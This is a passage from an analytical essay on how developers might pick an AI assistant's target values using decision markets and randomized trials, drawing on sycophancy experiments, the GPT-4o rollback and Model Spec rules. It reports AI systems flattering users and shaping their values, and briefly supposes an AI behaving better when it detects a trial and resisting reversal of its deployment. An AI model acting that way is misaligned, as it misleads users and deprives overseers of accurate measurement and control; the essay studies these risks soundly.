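The candid assistant wins as long as the judgement before adoption gets more than half the weight. But a large enough change in values can outweigh any fixed reluctance. In the happy parent example, the person values parenthood at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, for a weighted average of 38, against 12 for staying childless. Pettigrew accepts that this makes the nudge legitimate. A developer using the same formula would have to accept a flattering assistant that changed people's values enough, unless the developer had a reason to discount the new values. Pettigrew allows a person to give no weight to a self whose values are morally abhorrent, but enjoying agreement is hardly abhorrent. Many people have also never settled how much their future selves should count, so the developer would be setting the weights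 for them.

| Whose judgement counts | Choice in the example | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| People who have used neither assistant | Candid, 60% to 45% | Both figures, before it chooses |
| People who have used the assistant they judge | Accommodating, 85% to 70% | One figure after adoption, or both in a randomized trial |
| Each group, on both assistants | Each group picks its own | One row after adoption, or both rows in a trial that asks about both |
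| All groups, by agreement | Neither | The same figures |
| A weighted average over time | Depends on the weights | The figures, but not the right weights |
| People with ideal knowledge and judgement | Unknown | Nothing directly |

Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition under the last of these standards. Applying that standard requires someone to first decide which idealized judge is the right one.

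### Selecting for influence without intending it

The final-judgement standard can reward manipulation even if nobody intends to manipulate users. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an assistant that serve people equally well but differ in how much a year of use lowers users' standards. The max rule picks the version that lowers them most. Random assignment and honest forecasts make this outcome more likely, because they identify that version more reliably.

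Training can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers after reading them, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones people preferred. Carroll and colleagues liken this to rewarding the final judgement, since an answer can get a good rating by persuading or flattering the reader.

Making the panel wait longer might not help. Carroll and colleagues find that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives each more time to succeed. It can also reveal delayed harms. Clickbait raises a user's engagement today but erodes trust later, so a system that optimises over a longer period has less reason to use it. A five-year test would therefore count against an assistant whose flattery users eventually tire of, but it would favour one whose users gradually become unable to see anything wrong with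 it.

Later work extends the criticism to the choice of target. Kanwal and Tran argue that a standard based on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their approval by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways developers treat changing values as fixed. They may adopt one set of values as a permanent target or tailor an assistant to whatever a user currently seems to prefer. A developer that used a decision market once and never revisited the result would be doing the first.

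### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common this is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be at fault, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

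Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomized experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where forum users had blamed the person who posted about it, and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. The table shows how the flattered participants' average ratings differed from the others'.

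| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also rated the flattering chatbot higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less willing to apologize or make amends. The evidence that flattery worsened their judgement is stronger in the first experiment, which used imagined conflicts where an outside group had found the person at fault. The second experiment deliberately used ambiguous situations, so participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. But in the first experiment, the comparison reply told people they were wrong, so part of the difference may come from that criticism rather than the flattery.

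Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, addressed the second problem by including a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed with users. They also tested longer use. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no assigned chatbot or discussed personal problems in twelve sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. The flattered group felt more understood than the neutral group, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to follow the advice. By the end, the flattered participants felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with an average gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

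The flattered group was also less satisfied with its social life, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. Three weeks of flattery changed what people compared their friends with, but it had no significant effect on how much time they spent with others or on their intellectual humility, and mood did not differ between the groups.

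In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Most of them (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A first-hand trial before adoption would therefore also have favoured the flattering chatbot. Consulting people before they have changed is not a safeguard if they form their opinions in a few minutes of use.

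Neither research team collected the ratings missing from the table. In the three-week study, people rated only the chatbot they had used, so we don't know whether those who had grown used to flattery would have rejected the neutral one. All of these ratings were also quick reactions, not considered judgements. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses users' own accounts of ChatGPT, suggests that information can change how people judge a chatbot. Some users who realized that the praise was flattery lost confidence in their work and no longer knew which replies to believe. Others still valued the emotional support.

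### Education also changes its judges

An adult who is glad to have gone to school is judging school with a mind it helped form. If that were enough to discredit the judgment, nobody's endorsement of their own education would count. If we relabel the accommodating assistant in the table as a literacy course, 85% of the people who took the course endorse it, compared with 30% of those who did something else. Most of us would trust the graduates' judgment, even though the numbers are the same as before.

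Carroll and colleagues point out that in Bob's case, the influence can seem desirable if a different story is attached to the same numbers, so the numbers alone may not determine the right standard. They add that influencing people is sometimes the main purpose of a system, as with educational assistants and therapy chatbots. To distinguish desirable from undesirable influence, we need to know how the judges changed.

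*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences people form by adapting to their circumstances are rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to tell the good ones from the bad. But the influence that shaped a preference may also have shaped the appraisal. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Her considered judgement favours obedience only because of that upbringing. A panel that endorses the accommodating assistant and approves of having come to endorse it could be in the same position.

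Colburn suggests looking for covert influence, meaning an influence that could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. The fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour once he knows he calls them sour only because they are out of reach. Similarly, if cinemagoers learn that they want ice cream because of adverts too brief to notice, they must either find another reason to want it or see the desire as an unwanted craving. By contrast, people who know their options are limited and deliberately learn to enjoy what they can have are not hiding anything from themselves. Elster called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy.

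Schooling usually passes this test. Pupils know their teachers are trying to change their minds, but can still accept what they learn because of the reasons the teachers give. An assistant's praise is less convincing to someone who knows it praises everyone.

The developer could run the test as an experiment by telling a random half of the accommodating group, before the vote, how it designed the assistant to respond and what the experiments on flattery found. If 85% of the uninformed half endorsed the assistant but only 50% of the informed half did, then 35 percentage points of the endorsement depended on not knowing these facts. The informed vote can be observed, so a market could pay forecasters for predicting it. But Colburn treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for independent judgement and leaves open whether it is sufficient. After a year with the accommodating assistant,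 some people may no longer mind being flattered, and telling them about it would not bring back their old standards.

Other proposals look at how the change happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences can shift over time, and distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones. A change has a better claim to legitimacy if people's later answers come from careful thought about all the information they were given. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic inquiry, which can change people's views while leaving them in charge of their own conclusions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, counts it as distortion when an AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's authentic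 values. One sign is that the user uncritically adopts the AI's confident moral verdict. Reviewers can look for that in transcripts, but deciding which values are authentic is as hard as deciding which judges to trust.

These tests apply to the candid assistant too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot, intended to make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, could have lasting effects. An assistant that spends a year pointing out what it believes are its users' mistakes has many more chances to influence them. Some of the 70% who endorse it may have learned to see their own errors, while others may have just adopted the assistant's opinions.

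## What can be randomized when choosing what an AI should serve

A developer that must release one assistant to everybody can make only one random draw. It can make many more if it varies the assistant's style by conversation, its default behaviour by user, or a rule by region. Smaller units limit the harm from a bad draw, but they also make considered endorsement harder to observe, because someone who sees both styles in one afternoon has little basis for judging a year with either. The times in this table are rough.

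| What varies | Example of a draw | Time to a considered verdict | Spillover between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply style, by conversation | Open with criticism or with praise | Minutes for a rating, days for second thoughts | High, since each user gets both styles |
| Default, by user | Start a new account with the candid or the accommodating assistant | Months to a year | Moderate, since users live and work together |
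| Rule, by region | Allow or forbid assistants to argue for a political candidate | A year or more, perhaps a full election cycle | Some, since people and messages cross borders |
| Target, for a society | Choose whose judgement every assistant serves | Many years | Total, since nobody is left to compare with |

### Reply styles and the GPT-4o rollback

Randomizing the style for each conversation produces data quickly. If 100,000 users each hold ten conversations and 5% of the conversations use the less favoured style, the developer can collect up to 50,000 ratings of it within days. But those ratings measure only how users felt about a reply at the time. They can't show whether a year of praise lowers people's standards, because every user gets both styles and each style affects how the other comes across. For example, praise may sound hollow from an assistant that was critical an hour earlier.

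OpenAI relied on immediate reactions when it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's A/B tests, in which it gave the update to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compared their reactions with other users'. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the update because users had reacted positively.

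The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The update had made the model so eager to please that it fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI concluded that it should not have launched the update.

The problem was what the tests measured, so better randomization would not have helped. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, so the tests partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve. A decision market settled on those ratings would have had the same problem. Testers who suspected something was wrong could not have profited by betting on it, because the most accurate forecast was still that ratings would be high. OpenAI's account includes no figures from the tests and no survey of what users thought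 months later, so we don't know how much users' considered judgments would have differed from the ratings.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over expert concerns, even when A/B results look good. A developer that combined such a veto with a decision market would have to apply the veto before trading began, or let the experts trade. If the experts decided after trading whether to veto the winning option, using knowledge the traders lacked, decision selection bias would return.

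### A default drawn for each user

To learn what people think after a year with one assistant, the developer has to keep each person on the same assistant all year. Suppose the developer has 100,000 users, and the forecasts are 0.80 for the accommodating assistant and 0.70 for the candid one. The developer gives each user a 5% chance of getting the candid assistant, so about 5,000 people get it.

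If all 5,000 give a verdict, the 95% margin of error on their endorsement rate is

1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / 5,000),

where q is the true rate. The margin is largest when q is 0.50, at about 1.4 percentage points either way. If the forecasts are right, 3,500 of these people will endorse their assistant instead of the 4,000 who would have endorsed the accommodating one. The price of the information is 500 endorsements out of an expected 80,000.

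| Share given the candid assistant | Users | Margin of error | Endorsements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 500 |
| 1% | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 100 |
| 0.4% | 400 | ±4.9 points | 40 |
| 0.1% | 100 | ±9.8 points | 10 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people and loses four times as many endorsements. If the developer only wants to confirm a gap of about 10 points, 400 people are enough. Precision depends on the number of people, not their share of all users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and 5,000 of them would be one in 100,000.

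Randomizing by user also simplifies the payments. Each user has only a 5% chance of getting the candid assistant, but the developer is certain to observe a group of users with each assistant, so it can score both forecasts. The developer can therefore pay ordinary quadratic scores without multiplying any of them by twenty. Sampling error in a group's endorsement rate makes the payments less predictable but doesn't change the forecasters' incentives.

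People who quit are a bigger threat to the estimate than sampling error. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 find the candid assistant unbearable and quit, and only 30% of them would have endorsed it. If 80% of the remaining 4,000 endorse it, the developer measures 80% when the rate for the whole group is 70%. That 10-point error is as large as the gap the trial was meant to measure. The developer has to keep surveying the people who quit and count them in the group it assigned them to.

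The same goes for people who stay but change their settings. The trial then estimates the effect of starting with a candid default rather than the effect of a year of candour. A developer choosing a default needs the first estimate.

A deliberative panel of 5,000 people is expensive, so the developer may question only 500 of them. The margin of error then rises to about 4.4 points. The other 4,500 still use the assistant that forecasters expect to do worse, but their experience adds nothing to the estimate. The developer should give that assistant to no more people than it plans to question.

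### Regions and a single society-wide draw

Some rules make little sense to randomize user by user. For example, if assistants may argue for political candidates, the effects reach everyone who votes in the same election. The developer can instead randomize by region, so that people who affect one another are mostly under the same rule.

Suppose the 100,000 users live in 40 regions of 2,500 each, and the developer randomly picks two regions to receive the less favoured rule. That rule again reaches 5,000 people, but their verdicts are no longer independent, because a local scandal can shift every verdict in a region at once. If these regional differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of two regions has a margin of error of about 1.96 × 8 / √2 = 11 points, however many people vote.

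In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes a decision maker would otherwise accept, and this suits the setting well. When the developer introduces a new rule in 40 regions, it can keep the old rule in two of them, chosen at random. Residents of those two regions lose only the expected improvement, and nobody has to live under a new rule that forecasters advised against.

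If a whole society has one target, it can't be divided into groups that get different ones. The table holds the 10-point gap and the 5% floor fixed and varies only the unit of the draw.

| | Drawn by user | Drawn by region | Drawn once for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given the less favoured option | 5,000 | 5,000, in two regions | Nobody (95%) or all 100,000 (5%) |
| Expected endorsements lost, averaged over draws | 500 | 500 | 500 |
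| Expected endorsements lost in the worst draw | about 500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Margin of error for the less favoured option | ±1.4 points | ±11 points | Usually no data at all |

The average loss is the same in all three columns, but the society-wide draw gives almost no information because it produces only one observation, of one option. A million votes would precisely measure what people thought after living through those particular years, but would give no information about the other target. Repeating the draw wouldn't help much. If the society chose again every ten years, it would take 200 years on average to test the less favoured target for the first time, and by then both the people and the AI systems would have changed.

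### Estimating from recorded choices

A developer may already have records of which users got which assistant and whether they endorsed it. If it also recorded the probability of each assignment, it can use inverse-probability weighting to correct for how it assigned the assistants. Each person who received an option counts as 1/d people, where d is that person's probability of being assigned that option.

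In this example, the developer has 100,000 users, half of whom trust AI companies and half of whom are wary of them. It gave the candid assistant to 90% of the trusting users and 10% of the wary ones, and the accommodating assistant to the rest. The endorsement rates are those from the earlier example of decision selection bias.

| | Trusting users who endorsed | Wary users who endorsed | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
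|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 36,000 of 45,000 | 2,000 of 5,000 | 76% | 60% |
| Accommodating | 4,250 of 5,000 | 20,250 of 45,000 | 49% | 65% |

For the candid assistant, the weighted count is 36,000 / 0.9 + 2,000 / 0.1 = 60,000 endorsements out of 100,000, or 60%. The unweighted rate is 76% only because most people given that assistant were already trusting. The weighted rates are what the developer would have seen if it had given everybody the same assistant.

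The developer can also use the same records to test the hunch that trusting users should get candour and wary users should not. Under that policy, 36,000 / 0.9 + 20,250 / 0.9 = 62,500 people would endorse their assistant, fewer than if everyone got the accommodating one. The developer can make this comparison without having tried either policy in full.

The method works for the same reason as inverse-probability payments. An endorsement enters the records with probability d and then counts 1/d times, so on average it counts once. Like those payments, the method fails when d is zero. If the developer had never given the candid assistant to wary users, the records would account for 40,000 endorsements among trusting users but contain no data on the 50,000 wary users. The endorsement rate for the whole population could then be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and collecting more records of the same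 kind would not narrow the range.

Chen and colleagues proved that honest forecasts require a positive probability for every option. Estimation also requires that every kind of person whose verdict might differ has a positive probability of getting every option. Giving each option to at least 5% of users overall is not enough if all of that 5% are trusting users. Very small probabilities are also risky. If only 500 wary users had received the candid assistant, each with a probability of 1%, each of their verdicts would count a hundred times.

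Most records don't include probabilities. When users pick their own settings, or staff decide case by case, an analyst has to estimate d from what the developer recorded about each person. If people also chose candour for unrecorded reasons, the weights will be wrong and bias will remain after the correction.

### Settling bets on a small trial

The developer can separate the decision that settles the bets from the decision that matters most. In a pilot design, a small randomized trial settles every bet, and the developer makes the large choice by following the forecasts.

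1. The developer writes down the options, the panel's question and the date of the vote.
2. It recruits 2,000 people and assigns 1,000 at random to each assistant.
3. Traders forecast the endorsement rate in each group, and the markets close before anybody knows the verdicts.
4. The developer adopts the assistant with the higher forecast for everyone outside the trial.
5. A year later both groups vote, and the developer pays the traders according to the results.

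Ines now earns her full reward for correcting the candid assistant's price, even if the accommodating assistant's price stays higher. She would lose money by pushing the other price down, because both forecasts will resolve. The developer follows the max rule where the stakes are high and never has to force an unpopular assistant on the public. If the forecasts are right, the pilot results in about 100 fewer endorsements.

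When bets settle only if a rare coin toss makes the decision, traders tie up money in bets that will almost certainly be refunded. This design also avoids that problem, because the trial always takes place. Someone who wants the accommodating assistant released can still distort the forecasts, but has to pay to do so every time.

A developer that can wait a year for the trial may not need a market to choose between two assistants. But a market gives an answer now, and it can cover more candidates than anyone can afford to test. With a hundred draft specifications, the developer could follow Dynomight's plan for expensive trials by testing five at random and refunding the bets on the rest.

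The pilot gives no reason to believe that choosing an assistant for everybody will turn out like choosing one for a few people. Suppose only 60% of people endorse a candid assistant when few others have one, because some resent being criticised while their colleagues hear praise. If everybody had one, 75% would endorse it. The accommodating assistant gets 70% in either case. Prices in a perfectly accurate pilot market would be 60% and 70%, so the developer would adopt the accommodating assistant for everybody, even though more people would endorse the candid one. Ines may know about this effect, but she can't earn anything from it, because bets settle on the pilot.

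The developer could instead run the pilot in whole towns, which would capture the effect among colleagues, but it would then be randomizing a handful of towns rather than thousands of users. Making a trial more like the large choice generally leaves fewer independent draws. The people in the trial must also resemble everyone else, and a year must be long enough for the option's effects on people's standards to appear.

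The large choice can alter the pilot. If the developer releases the accommodating assistant to the public in step 4, the 1,000 people with the candid one will spend their year surrounded by users of the accommodating one. The forecasts then influence the outcomes that settle them, and traders may again gain by steering the choice. The developer can prevent this by delaying the public release for a year, until the pilot has ended.

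A pilot also relies on the AI behaving the same way in the trial as in general use. A system that could tell it was in a trial might behave better until the trial ended. Some options also can't be tested at a small scale. A thousand people can spend a year using a chatbot that defers to a citizens' assembly, but their judgment of it is weak evidence about an AI that defers to the same assembly while running a country's institutions.

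### Options that nobody should draw

A decision market can leave out options that no developer would serve to users, such as an assistant that helps them build a biological weapon. It can still reward honest forecasts for the remaining options, as long as each has a chance of being chosen. According to Fortune (2026), the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution for Claude include a ban on meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks.

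A developer that excludes an option can't use the market to find out whether the exclusion was a mistake. If it opens a market on that option anyway, the bets are certain to be refunded, so traders can post any number they like. This loses the developer little when it is sure about the exclusion. To check an exclusion, it has to rely on arguments, or on forecasts of a stand-in such as an expert panel's opinion of the written proposal. Whoever draws up the list of exclusions therefore has power that the market doesn't check.

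The list has to be final before trading starts. Suppose the developer instead refuses to release anything whose forecast ends below 0.30. Someone who dislikes the accommodating assistant can then push its price to 0.29. If nobody corrects the price, the assistant isn't released and the developer never scores the false forecast, so the person who made it loses nothing.

Irreversible options are a harder case, because an irreversible option need not be monstrous. A society might reasonably consider handing some public function to an AI in a way that it could never take back. A fixed floor is dangerous here even if it is low. If the society repeats the decision every year and gives the option a 5% chance each time, the probability that it has adopted the option is

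1 − 0.95ⁿ after n years,

which is 51% after 14 years and 92% after 50. A 1% floor reaches 50% after 69 years. Forecasters could advise against the option every single year, and the society would probably end up with it regardless. For a reversible option, the same floor means a bad year now and then.

The society could halve the chance each year, for example from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%, which keeps the total risk below 10%. But inverse-probability payments would then double each year, from 20 times the ordinary score to 40 to 80. The random draw is also worth less from the start, because much of the value of testing an option comes from being able to change course afterwards.

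Other options could destroy the means of judging them. An AI might persuade people that deliberation is a waste of time, or take control of the institutions that would organize a panel. Giving such an option a positive chance of being chosen doesn't produce an accurate forecast, because choosing it may not lead to a verdict. Suppose it has a 40% chance of ending in endorsement, a 10% chance of ending in rejection, and a 50% chance of ending with nobody able to vote or to pay the winners. Traders consider only the cases in which they can be paid. The chance of endorsement in those cases is 0.40 / 0.50, so an honest market prices the option at 80%, twice its true chance of endorsement.

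The developer could declare in advance that a missing verdict counts as a rejection. That would lower the price to 40%, but only if traders believed that somebody would still be there to pay them. Excluding the option is safer, but the people who draw up the list then have to recognize it from its description, and an option that works by gradually changing what people approve of may sound harmless.

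### Assigning people to an option predicted to be worse

Even with the dangerous options removed, the developer in the user-level case gives 5,000 people an assistant that its own forecasts rate 10 points lower. Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. That defence is harder to use with a decision market, because the market publishes a forecast that one option is worse.

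The number could be wrong, though, and the trial is how the developer would find out. Suppose there is a probability π that the forecasters have the two assistants the wrong way round, and the candid one is really 10 points better. Without a trial, all 100,000 users keep the accommodating assistant for two years. With a trial, 5,000 of them use the candid one in the first year, and everyone gets the better assistant in the second. The expected gain in endorsements is

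10,500π − 500(1 − π) = 11,000π − 500,

which is positive if π is above about 4.5%. Few forecasters of a year-long change in people's opinions could honestly claim to be that reliable.

This calculation adds up gains and losses across different people. The 5,000 bear the expected loss in the first year, and most of the benefit goes to the other 95,000. A lottery makes this fair in the sense that everyone had the same chance of bearing the loss, provided the developer doesn't keep drawing the same people, but the burden still isn't voluntary.

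Counting endorsements also treats all disappointments alike. A gap of 10 points might mean that 500 people find their assistant a little tiresome, or that a few of them take terrible advice at a bad moment in their lives. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update raises concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. A developer that expected such harm should not assign anyone to the option, however informative the result would be.

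Consent removes much of the objection to randomizing individual users. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to let users who want to give feedback test some updates early. A developer could recruit for its trial the same way, tell people that their assistant will be chosen at random, and let them leave at any time. But volunteers may differ from other users. They may enjoy criticism more than most, for example, so random assignment among them gives an accurate answer about volunteers that may not hold for everybody else.

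A regional rule is harder to opt out of, because a resident who dislikes the rule on political persuasion still has neighbours whose assistants follow it. Consent then has to come through a legitimate public decision, and the case for consenting is stronger when the draw only delays a change. For a single society-wide target, the people who would have to agree to the lottery also want the better option, and they know before the draw which one the forecasts favour.

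### Varying the clauses of a published specification

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, gives an idea of where such draws would be acceptable. The revision reorganized it around five values for the model: carrying out what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can override it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes five levels in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*. The last column below is an inference from these levels, not OpenAI's policy.

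| Level | Who can override the rule | Draw that would respect it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Users or developers, even implicitly through context | By conversation or by user |
| User | Users, by explicit instruction | By user, among people who agree beforehand |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the model | By product, with the company's agreement |
| System | OpenAI alone, for example by product or by the user's age | By product, if no group loses a protection |
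| Root | Nobody, within a conversation | None |

Tone and length are among the easiest things to randomize. In October OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules and left tone and length to people's preferences, so choosing them at random deprives no one of anything.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains that users can change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only by explicit instruction, because these defaults might otherwise drift without anybody noticing. The October version of the Model Spec keeps objectivity as a stronger default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not treat a prediction of what they would like to hear as a request for one.

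Randomizing without telling users would also fit poorly with an older promise. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised that personalization and localization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products would never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. This is one of the document's red-line principles, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found unchanged in October. However, a user who knowingly joins a trial can give the explicit instruction that the rule requires.

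OpenAI could randomize only some of the differences between the two assistants in the running example. It could vary how readily an assistant volunteers criticism, though it also doesn't want the assistant to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. It could not, without telling them, give some users an accommodating assistant that changed its factual answers to fit their views.

In October, OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as unexpected costs or harm to other people's work, from root level to user level. A trial might now vary how often an agent stops to ask about a trade-off between cost and speed. It could not vary how careful the agent is with a colleague's files, because the colleague has not consented. The move shows that OpenAI can rewrite rules that no user can change.

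Rules on human oversight should not be randomized. A new root-level principle requires GPT to cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and forbids it to undermine their control over future models. An assistant without that duty might resist the end of its trial, so the developer could not count on being able to reverse the random choice. OpenAI also wants GPT to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's reason is that safety measurements are accurate only if the model behaves consistently in training, testing and use. Pilots also depend on that consistency.

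Regional draws face the same limits. In its approach to localization, OpenAI says its red lines apply wherever its models run, including in its programme for national governments. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Anthropic may give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice or cybersecurity, but these must never conflict with the constitution as a whole. A trial could vary some of those guidelines while keeping the hard constraints fixed.

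One of OpenAI's new examples would make a good trial of considered endorsement. A user has told GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering without comment and flatly refusing as violations, and wants GPT to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. A developer could randomize the wording of that question across users, then ask them a month later whether they were glad of how the assistant handled such moments. The developer would learn most from trials of difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with such cases.

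Two practical problems would remain. First, OpenAI revises the document often. The October version is the eighth since May 2024, or about one every four months, and it replaced a version that was only ten weeks old. A panel that deliberated after a year would often be judging a text that OpenAI had already replaced. Second, the text is only a rough guide to behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants them to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Changing one clause may therefore change the behaviour very little, or change it in situations the clause doesn't mention, so a trial has to randomize the trained model, and traders have to forecast the panel's verdicts on that model.

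The five values themselves are closer to a society-wide choice because they apply to everyone who uses GPT. OpenAI chose them without randomizing, although it has asked the public where they disagree with the balance, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Within a conversation, OpenAI doesn't let GPT treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A developer that chose its values by following a market would be acting on such predictions for all its users at once, and it couldn't learn in advance from a pilot what they would decide after living with the result.
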